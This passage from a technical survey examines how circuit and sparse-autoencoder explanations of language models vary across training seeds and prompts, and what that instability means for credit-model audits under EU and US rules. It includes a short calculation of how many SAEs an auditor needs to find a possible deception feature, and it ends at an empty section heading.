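| Task | Copying a random word | Completing names |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What changed | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven analyst choices |
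| Search method | ACDC, with one threshold per model | Six gradient-based scoring methods |
| Circuit size | 847–3,976 edges in the four larger models | 10–10,000 edges |
| Average accuracy of the circuits | 80–97% in the four larger models | 51–95%, depending on size |

The task may account for part of the difference. Copying a random word needs one simple rule, and the larger Pythia models follow it almost perfectly. Completing a name involves several steps, and GPT-2 small has backup heads that can take over some of them. Searches therefore have more ways to select different edges. Chen and colleagues, for example, found nearly separate circuits.

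The search method probably matters too. Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, on the copying task. Its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the four larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working circuit. Some of Mahale's circuits may have been poor for the same reason, although the largest were accurate.

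Despite these differences, Mahale's results still matter for an audit. Circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges are about as large as many in the copying study, yet they led to different claims in more than half of comparisons. If circuits with different edges are interchangeable, a claim such as "the late layers perform this task" is harder to defend, because another equally good circuit might support the same claim about the early layers.

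The network with two copied units has the same problem. One auditor could report that the first unit produces the answer, and another that the second unit does. Each circuit works, but neither claim describes the whole network. It would be more accurate to report that either unit is enough to produce the answer, and both auditors could confirm this.

For real models, Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. In their experiments, this raised circuit accuracy by about five percentage points. They also warn against a common test that keeps every outgoing connection from a selected component instead of only the selected edges. For the edges found in all five conditions, testing this way raised accuracy by 22–85 percentage points. An auditor who quotes the higher figure can say that the selected components are enough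 for the task, but not that the listed edges are.

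## Sparse-autoencoder features across training seeds

Two auditors looking for a circuit among GPT-2 small's attention heads start from the same 144 heads. If they use SAE features instead, each may have to train an SAE first, and different seeds can leave them with different sets of features to search.

### What SAE training leaves open

An SAE takes a vector h of a model's activations and computes

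z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z holds one activation value per feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The rows of W_enc are the encoder directions, the columns of W_dec are the decoder directions, and the two b terms are constant offsets. The function σ sets most of the values in z to zero. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z)

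The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. In a ReLU SAE, σ replaces negative values with zero, and R(z) is an L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values and needs no penalty.

Many different SAEs can have almost the same loss. Some of the differences between them are harmless, such as numbering the features in another order, but others change the features themselves. Suppose a model's activations lie in a plane and include the point (3, 1). An SAE with features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can represent this point with feature activations of 3 and 1. Another SAE, with features along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, can represent it with feature activations of 2.83 and 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct every point (x, y) with 0 ≤ y ≤ x exactly, using at most two active features.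 For a TopK SAE with k = 2, the loss is therefore zero with either pair of features, however much data of this kind the analyst adds.

An L1 penalty can favor one pair of axes over the other. At the point (3, 1), the penalty is proportional to 4 for the first pair and 4.24 for the second. At (2, 2), it is proportional to 4 for the first pair and 2.83 for the second. Which pair has the lower total penalty therefore depends on where most of the data lies.

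Each diagonal axis has a cosine of 0.71 with the nearest original axis, so the features would barely pass the usual cut-off of 0.7. The mismatch can be larger in more dimensions. In four, every axis in a second set can have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis in the first, so none would match.

Song and colleagues point to a theorem that gives conditions for a single answer. Suppose no two different combinations of up to k features produce the same vector. Then two SAEs that reconstruct a suitable set of examples exactly, with at most k active features each time, must have the same features apart from order and scale. For F features, a suitable set exists with this many examples:

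k × [F! / (k!(F − k)!)]²

With 16 features and k = 3, the formula gives 940,800 examples. Far fewer can be enough: TopK SAEs of that size recovered the true features of artificial data from 50,000 examples, with an average cosine of 0.97. But with 16,384 features and k = 64, the formula gives about 10³⁶³ examples, while a typical training run uses around a billion. The condition on combinations also fails if three features lie in one plane and k is at least 2, because points in the plane then have several descriptions. The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible in principle, but not that SAEs trained on language models have one.

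### From two seeds to 96

Paulo and Belrose found the 42% overlap between two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each. They trained both on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each new SAE, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The actual share is far higher, so some features recur across runs while others appear in only one. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as seeds were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data much better than one that falls to zero. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them.

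Features without a match can still be meaningful. One such feature is for country names in Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.87 in a test of how well it predicts where the feature is active. The average for all features was 0.72.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured each feature's chance of reappearing. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, with 16,384 features and k = 64, on activations from a middle layer of GPT-2. Only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, but few features were close to that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. They call these two groups stable and unstable. The rest fell in between, mostly towards the ends of the range.

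Rare features are less repeatable across seeds. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-160M, where the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

Stable and unstable features also tend to have different descriptions. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100 features. An auditor with only one SAE therefore has a rough warning sign, because a rare feature that responds to a spelling pattern is less likely to reappear under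 another seed.

### What the unstable features contribute

To find out how much unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some features' activations to zero and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. They also put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the model's next-token prediction error. The researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing many unstable features worsened both measures only slightly, while removing far fewer stable features worsened them much more.

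This is reassuring for claims about how a model handles ordinary text, but it is weaker evidence about unusual text because an average over many tokens can hide a feature that matters in a few passages.

The unstable features also lie in similar parts of the feature space across seeds. A classifier trained to recognise them from their decoder directions in one SAE did almost as well on SAEs from other seeds, with F1 scores of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable. The main directions spanned by the unstable features in one SAE also accounted for the unstable features in another SAE about as well as for those in the first. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar result for Pythia-70M, where SAEs from two seeds learned different features but had similar feature spaces overall.

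An experiment with artificial data shows how SAE features can differ between seeds. The data had 32 dimensions and contained 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs found the other 80 under almost every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs had found the plane but divided it into features differently under different seeds.

The individual features in the plane could be partly recovered. Gerasimov and colleagues selected examples in which only one unstable feature was active, corrected that feature by adding back the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features. The method requires knowing how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a language model, but the result suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from the SAE's training rather than the data.

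The plane simplifies what happens in GPT-2, where the unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. Subspaces that large overlap considerably even by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable features may not arise from a choice of axes.

#### Plausible features in a random network

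A convincing description is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the features still had descriptions that scored well in automatic tests, as Heap and colleagues had found for random networks in 2025. But hardly any of the features were stable across seeds, over a wide range of cosine cut-offs, so retraining the SAE revealed a problem that the description scores did not.

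The same training procedure produced many stable features for the trained model and few for the random one, so the procedure alone can't explain the stable features. Showing that the trained model uses each stable feature takes a separate test.

### Why the percentages differ

Published figures for the overlap between seeds range from under 2% to over 90%, partly because the SAEs differ in size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with 15 features under five seeds, and 93.3% of the features matched. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the share fell from 91.8% for SAEs with 512 features to 54.5% for those with 32,768, although the larger ones also had twice as many active features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports the lowest figure, for ordinary TopK SAEs trained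 on Pythia-70M.

| Study | Features per SAE | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | Share of features matched | 93.3% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | Average chance of reappearing | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | Share found in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | Share of features matched | 54.5% |
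| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | Share matched in both encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | About 131,000 | Share matched in both encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | 16,384 | Share matched in both encoder and decoder | Under 2% |
| Song and colleagues | 16,384 | Average cosine of matched features | 0.80 |

The last figure, 0.80, is a consistency score, not a percentage of features. In the study by Song and colleagues, about 83% of matched pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58, so no more than about 83% could be above the usual cut-off of 0.7. They also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest consistency. The 0.80 therefore shows what careful tuning can achieve, and an SAE chosen for other reasons may be less consistent.

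The effect of a sparse autoencoder's size on feature stability can differ between models and layers. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but in the main GPT-2 experiment it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

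The rule that decides which features are active also matters, as the next table shows for the same GPT-2 layer. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work with several values of k.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
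|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Most gains in stability come with worse reconstruction. JumpReLU is a partial exception. It matches the explained variance of the last TopK SAE with fewer unstable features, but it uses more active features per token.

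Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more repeatable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse. Their score averages over all features, including those that are almost never active, which were more common in their ReLU SAEs. Counting only commonly active features might change the ranking.

How similar the features are across seeds also depends on the loss used to train the SAE. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that ReLU SAEs trained to reconstruct GPT-2's activations had similar features under two seeds, while SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output did not. When the loss also required the activations in later layers to stay close to the originals, the features were again similar across seeds. Evidently, many sets of features can produce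 the same output, and the additional requirement rules some of them out.

### Whether features have to be repeatable

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model really uses. On this view, SAEs trained with different seeds can decompose the same activations in different ways, and more than one of these decompositions can be useful.

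Song and colleagues argue that researchers should require features to be consistent across training runs and routinely report how consistent they are. Otherwise a second team can't replicate a finding about a feature, and everyone has to label the features again after each run. Consistency also gives outsiders some reason to trust features learned from private data they can't inspect. Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but they want features to show a measured level of stability before anyone uses them to support claims about causes or safety.

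Their own experiments show that an SAE can be inconsistent across seeds and still find the right features. They generated data from 80 true features and trained SAEs with 160 features on it. Each SAE's best 80 features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between two SAEs was only 0.77. That lower average includes the 80 surplus features, which can differ freely between runs. Low overlap between seeds can therefore mean that the SAE is too large, even if its best features are correct.

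On artificial data, *Beyond SAEs* found a correlation of 0.90 between similarity across seeds and recovery of the true features, over many methods and settings. An auditor who doesn't know the true features can therefore treat agreement between seeds as a useful sign of accuracy, though all the runs could still share an error.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) suggests that different runs may find partly separate but equally "correct" sets of features. Researchers could then combine the sets, but the list would soon become long. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, 35% of the features in each of nine SAEs appeared in none of the others. Those features alone would number about 103,000, over three times as many as one SAE contains, and the results give no reason to think that nine runs would find every feature.

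How much repeatability matters depends on the audit claim. If a company uses one SAE feature to flag toxic messages, testing it on new messages measures how well the detector works, whether or not another seed would produce the same feature. But an auditor might instead claim that the model itself represents country names in Supreme Court citations as a distinct unit. If SAEs trained with most other seeds lack that feature, the unit may reflect only how one SAE divides the activations. Claims that a feature is absent depend even more on the seed.

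### Remedies

#### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They initialized a new SAE with these features and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. Pools from as few as four SAEs consisted mainly of features with a high chance of reappearing.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its average description score was higher (0.850 versus 0.818), as was its accuracy at identifying a concept from a single feature (0.673 versus 0.656). It did slightly worse on two tests of how cleanly removing features removes a concept (0.258 versus 0.269, and 0.090 versus 0.107).

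Pooling requires several training runs, and its results are stable because it leaves out features that seldom reappear. It works well for producing a list that another auditor could confirm, but not for finding rare features. The brief training also made some of the features less repeatable again, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

#### Penalising large weights

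Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) weights. With the penalty, the share of live features that matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35% in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M.

But roughly 90% of the features died during training. With k = 40, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The 35% that were shared amount to about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 before, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller size, but they did not compare their SAE with an ordinary one that started with about 1,700 features.

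They also tested whether single features could steer the model's output towards a concept. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. However, the test left out features without a valid description, which made up 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE and none of those from the ordinary one. Counting the excluded features as failures would lower the penalised SAE's rate to 8.0%.

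#### Solving for each input separately

An ordinary encoder computes all the feature activations in a single step, and they are often not the best ones for the SAE's own decoder directions. The method proposed in *Beyond SAEs*, called ConSDL, removes the encoder. For each activation vector x, it searches for the non-negative feature activations a that minimise

½‖x − W_dec a − b_dec‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_F)

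It then recalculates the sizes of the nonzero activations without the penalty, and updates the decoder directions. Another term in the loss discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

ConSDL's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 between seeds, averaged over two image models and two language models. The paper reports that this is 17.6% higher than the average for six other kinds of SAE, which implies an average of about 0.71, but only 1.9% higher than the most consistent of the six. The improvement over the strongest alternative was larger for feature activations, whose correlation between seeds was 0.78, or 13.3% higher.

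On one image model, the full ConSDL method had a cosine of 0.78, and a version without the term that discourages similar features had 0.85. But 5,564 of that version's 12,288 features were duplicates, and its score fell when the researchers removed them. Consistency scores should therefore come with a count of duplicate and dead features. ConSDL also takes longer to train, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models.

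#### Adding constraints to the features

Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced archetypal SAEs, which tie each feature to typical points in the training data. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes their reported stability across seeds to initialization, because K-Means clustering gave every run the same starting points. If so, the runs agree partly because they were not independent. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text and could not get competitive reconstructions.

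Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, began from the same seed. They warn that other researchers' success in matching features between its layers probably depends on the shared seed. An auditor who compares two SAEs should check that they had different starting weights.

Ordered SAEs, also from 2025, require the first few features to reconstruct the activations as well as possible on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. In the example of the plane, the first axis would have to be the best single direction for the data, so the two pairs of axes would no longer be equally good unless the data were symmetrical. HierarchicalTopK applies a similar idea to the number of active features. Its stable share was 72%, compared with 52% for TopK with the same k.

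Brzozowski and Chung propose a different constraint, which fixes the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions at 1. This is the value needed for perfect reconstruction in a simple case with one feature. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with this constraint and about 65,000 features were more similar across seeds than ordinary TopK SAEs throughout training. The constraint also almost eliminated dead features and added no settings to tune.

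### Attribution graphs between seeds

Researchers also use SAE features as the nodes of attribution graphs, which show how features at one layer influence features at the next. Each entry in a graph is the rate at which the score of a later feature changes with the activation of an earlier one. The score is the value that a TopK SAE calculates before it selects the k largest. If D contains the decoder directions at the first layer, E the encoder directions at the next, and J the rates of change in the model between them, the graph is

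W = EJD

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how much of one seed's graph can be reconstructed from another's, using SAEs from six seeds at two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. Li compared one-to-one matching with writing each feature as a weighted sum of a few features from the other seed. If these sums are exact, so that D_A = D_B M and E_A = N E_B, the graphs satisfy W_A = N W_B M.

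One-to-one matching had a reconstruction score of 0.22, and the weighted sums scored 0.57, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an empty graph. Only 20% of the decoder directions could be written using a single feature from the other seed. Comparing two graphs feature by feature therefore makes them look more different than they are, although the weighted sums still missed 43% of the graph by this measure.

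Published graphs usually show only the active features, which causes further disagreement. The reconstruction of the first SAE's active features scored 0.85 when the second graph kept all its features, but 0.47 when it kept only its active ones. Most of the loss came from features that narrowly missed the top k. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss, whereas adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. A feature that appears in only one of two graphs may have been just below the cut-off in the other, so auditors should keep the scores of near misses.

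Li also trained SAEs from the same starting weights but with the data in a different order. Keeping only the active features then lowered the score by 0.34, almost as much as the 0.38 drop between seeds. The studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues used the same data order in every run. Two auditors who train their SAEs independently could therefore disagree more than those studies suggest.

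A graph of SAE features can predict feature activations accurately and still predict the model's behaviour poorly. Li built a graph that reselects the top k features after each intervention, which cut the median error in predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li used those predictions to forecast changes in the model's choice of verb form, the average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

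### Reworded prompts

A saved SAE's features are fixed, but rewording a prompt can change which ones are active. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a paraphrase in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They used TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and grouped the features by how often they were active.

As the SAEs grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and k increased with them, the probability fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features (active on 0.5–5% of inputs) and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common features (active on at least half of inputs). Common features have an advantage because a feature active on half of all inputs would be active on an unrelated text about half the time.

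Huang and colleagues then varied the number of features and k separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average for rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while varying the number of features changed it by at most 1.9 percentage points. The group of features nearest the cut-off disappeared in 94.1% of cases after rewording, compared with 0.6% for the group furthest away. Near misses at the cut-off therefore affect comparisons between paraphrases as well as between seeds.

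Some of these changes are correct, such as a feature for the word "film" turning off when a paraphrase says "movie", so Huang and colleagues do not treat the probability as a test of meaning. They also trained SAEs to keep the original text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the probability for rare features by 8.8 points with little effect on reconstruction. Such training could discourage features that respond to wording, so it suits claims about meaning better than claims about how the model processes particular words.

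*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding context or a wrapper to a prompt changed the set of active features more than local edits did.

### Fine-tuned and pruned models

After a developer updates a language model, an auditor could train a new SAE or keep using the old one. The existing evidence is mostly about keeping the old one. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared SAEs trained on a base model with SAEs trained on the version tuned to follow instructions. The two kinds of SAE had almost identical effects on the tuned model's performance when inserted into it, at every layer tested except the deepest. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning and found that activations changed much for only a small subset of SAE features.

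The effects of pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the computing resources it needs, depended on the method. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), an existing SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original Gemma 3 1B. Removing half the weights raised this to 2.4% with a method called Wanda and to 7.7% with a method that simply removes the smallest weights. The second method also reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5, so a feature could be inactive as a side effect of pruning.

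These studies test whether an old set of features still fits a modified model, but a good fit doesn't show that each feature still has the same role. None of them retrained the language model from scratch with a new seed, which would be the closest equivalent to the lender's retrained models. Reusing the saved SAE on an updated model at least avoids adding differences from a new SAE seed, provided the auditor checks the reconstruction error and retests the important features.

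## What regulators ask for and what instability costs an audit

Unstable explanations matter to an audit if they break a rule or lead to a bad finding. EU and US rules require lenders and AI developers to explain their systems in several ways, but none of the main provisions sets a minimum level of stability.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act places most of its requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. These include the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, which use it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer.

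Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret that output correctly. Annex IV lists the technical documentation providers must prepare. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them.

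| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Instructions that describe known risks and help deployers interpret the output | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14 | Overseers who can interpret the output correctly, given the tools available, and override it | Same dates |
| Annex IV, point 2 | The system's general logic, an assessment of measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and signed test reports | Same dates |
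| Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged, and Article 86 follows that date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether Alice could use this right today. The article also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and data protection law already entitles people to information about the logic of some automated decisions.

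Many older systems may be exempt from the requirements for longer. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Retraining a credit model with a new seed can change its explanations, but that alone probably would not count as a design change.

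None of the four provisions mentions seeds, reruns or a level of agreement. The technical standards could still set a numerical requirement, as could the guidelines that the European Commission has to issue on Articles 8 to 15. Where no harmonised standard applies, Annex IV requires providers to describe their own solutions, so two providers could choose different measures of stability.

Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 already requires providers to disclose unstable feature rankings, and they offer template wording. They cite point 3(b)(ii), which covers circumstances that affect accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but a ranking can be unstable without affecting accuracy. Point 3(b)(iii) fits better because it covers known or foreseeable circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk. Someone would still have to show how the ranking creates that risk, for example by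 misleading a reviewer who decides whether to overturn a refusal.

Annex IV doesn't require providers to identify circuits, although Mahale calls research on model internals "the obvious source" of evidence for it. A provider could instead describe a system's general logic through its design, training data and objectives. Mahale's results are a reason not to file unstable circuit claims, but they don't show that providers cannot meet Annex IV.

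### What US rules require

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to know why a lender refused them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

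These rules concern faithfulness more than stability. A lender breaks them if it reports the same wrong reason on every run, but it may comply even if its reasons change after retraining, as long as each notice correctly describes the model that made the decision.

The commentary also allows more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose Alice scores 10 points for savings and 12 for employment. The average applicant scores 20 for savings and 18 for employment, and the average applicant who just passed scores 14 and 17. Savings are Alice's weakest factor compared with all applicants (10 points below average, against 6 for employment), but employment is her weakest compared with those who just passed (5 points below, against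 4 for savings). Either reason is acceptable, so a second auditor needs to know which group the lender used before calling the notice wrong.

US banking regulators also issue guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. In April 2026 they replaced the 2011 version, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for information about those systems separately.

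The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, says the guidance sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) also quotes the agency's assurance that banks will face no supervisory criticism for not complying. The guidance therefore can't require a bank to reach any particular level of stability.

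### A credit notice with the wrong reason

A lender that runs SHAP once and copies the leading columns into a notice risks giving the wrong reasons. If two runs on the same model and application name different leading columns, at most one of them can match the exact SHAP calculation. Let d be the share of pairs of runs that disagree and e the share of single runs that are wrong. Each disagreement needs at least one wrong run, so d can be at most 2e, and

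e ≥ d/2

When Hwang and colleagues reran the FT-Transformer, the top column differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs on Give Me Some Credit and 4.4% on German Credit. At least 21% of single runs on Give Me Some Credit and 2% on German Credit must therefore have ranked the wrong column first. The true error rates could be higher, because two runs can agree on the same wrong column.

A credit notice usually gives several reasons, so a swap between first and second place may not matter. But the set of top three columns also changed in 49% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit and about 26% on German Credit, so at least 24% and 13% of single-run lists, respectively, are wrong. These figures are only a guide to real notices because they cover all test cases, not just refusals. They also rank columns by the size of their contribution regardless of sign, while a notice should list only factors that counted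 against the applicant.

An applicant who is given the wrong reason can also make the wrong change. Suppose a lender uses the earlier model, which considers only savings and credit amount, and refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.45. Alice's risk is 0.90. Typical savings would lower it to 0.40 and get her the loan, while a typical credit amount would lower it only to 0.50, which is still too high. Savings ranks first in the exact SHAP scores, but if a noisy run ranked credit amount first, Alice could request a smaller loan when she needed to save more.

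Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model whose inputs include annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of about 0.7–0.85 in lending data. They write that across 20 retrained models, SHAP can rank income as the main reason about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They conclude that the reason in the lender's notice then depends only on the randomness of training.

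That doesn't make the notice inaccurate, since it only has to describe the saved model. But the reason is arbitrary in the sense that the lender had no better grounds for using one model than another. A change in the order of the two factors also wouldn't affect a notice that listed both.

The even split is a possibility rather than a typical result, since none of the correlated pairs in the Lending Club data changed order.

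### When a discrimination audit is a coin flip

A proxy is a column that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Caraker and colleagues warn regulators that when inputs are highly correlated, a SHAP-based proxy audit's result is as random as a coin flip from one training seed to the next. Whether that is true depends on the audit's rule and the model.

Suppose an auditor fails a credit model if postcode ranks above income. If the two columns are interchangeable for predicting default, half of all retrained models will pass and half will fail. If income is usually more important, the odds are less even. They depend on Δ/σ, the average gap between the two columns' attributions divided by its standard deviation across retrained models. If the gaps are roughly normal, the results are:

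| Δ/σ | Retrained models that fail | Pairs of retrained models with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |

The coin flip in the first row is the worst case. It also concerns newly trained models rather than a saved one, so the warning applies most clearly when an auditor tests one model but also certifies later versions, or has to train a copy.

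Even a stable verdict may answer the wrong question. If postcode has a correlation of r with ethnicity and ρ with income, the correlation between income and ethnicity must lie in the range

ρr ± √[(1 − ρ²)(1 − r²)]

With r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99, the range is 0.37 to 0.62. Income then carries much of the same information about ethnicity as postcode. A model that relies on income would pass the auditor's rule but could disadvantage the same people. With ρ = 0.9, the range widens to 0.07 to 0.83, so the choice between the two columns could make a real difference to those people.

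An auditor can avoid relying on the ranking by comparing decisions, such as how often the model refuses applicants of different ethnic groups who went on to repay similar loans. This requires data on ethnicity, which lenders often lack. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 makes this data easier to obtain in the EU by allowing providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, if other data isn't sufficient. The comparison is also incomplete because repayment data exists only for applicants who received loans, but its result doesn't depend on how SHAP divides credit between correlated columns.

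### Features that an audit misses

An auditor who searches a model for a worrying SAE feature can also miss one that another seed would have revealed. If the feature appears in a newly trained SAE with probability p, and the SAEs are independent, the probability that it is absent from all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To have at least a 95% chance of seeing the feature, the auditor needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05:

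| Chance that the feature appears in one SAE | SAEs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The first row matches the average GPT-2 feature in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, but some features would take more than three SAEs to find. About 10% of features reappeared in at most 5% of runs, and an auditor could need 59 or more SAEs to find a particular one of these.

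An auditor can't know p for a feature that hasn't been found, and can only use the formula to set an upper limit on it. If none of n SAEs contains the feature, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 95% after one SAE, 45% after five and 14% after 20. An auditor who finds no deception feature in five SAEs can therefore report that such a feature, if it exists, probably appears in fewer than 45% of SAEs trained the same way. This is much weaker than reporting that the model has no such feature.

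A search for several features takes more SAEs. To have a 95% chance of finding all of ten independent features, each with p = 0.3, the auditor needs 15 SAEs, compared with nine for one such feature.

More SAEs also mean more false alarms. Suppose each SAE has 16,384 features and an automatic search wrongly flags one in a thousand as related to deception. One SAE then produces about 16 false alarms, nine produce about 147, and 59 produce about 967, although many of these will be near-duplicates.

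The formula covers only features that this type of SAE can learn and that the auditor recognises. If a model represented deception in a way that no SAE of this type could learn as a single feature, auditors would not find it however many seeds they used.

### Choosing the most favourable run

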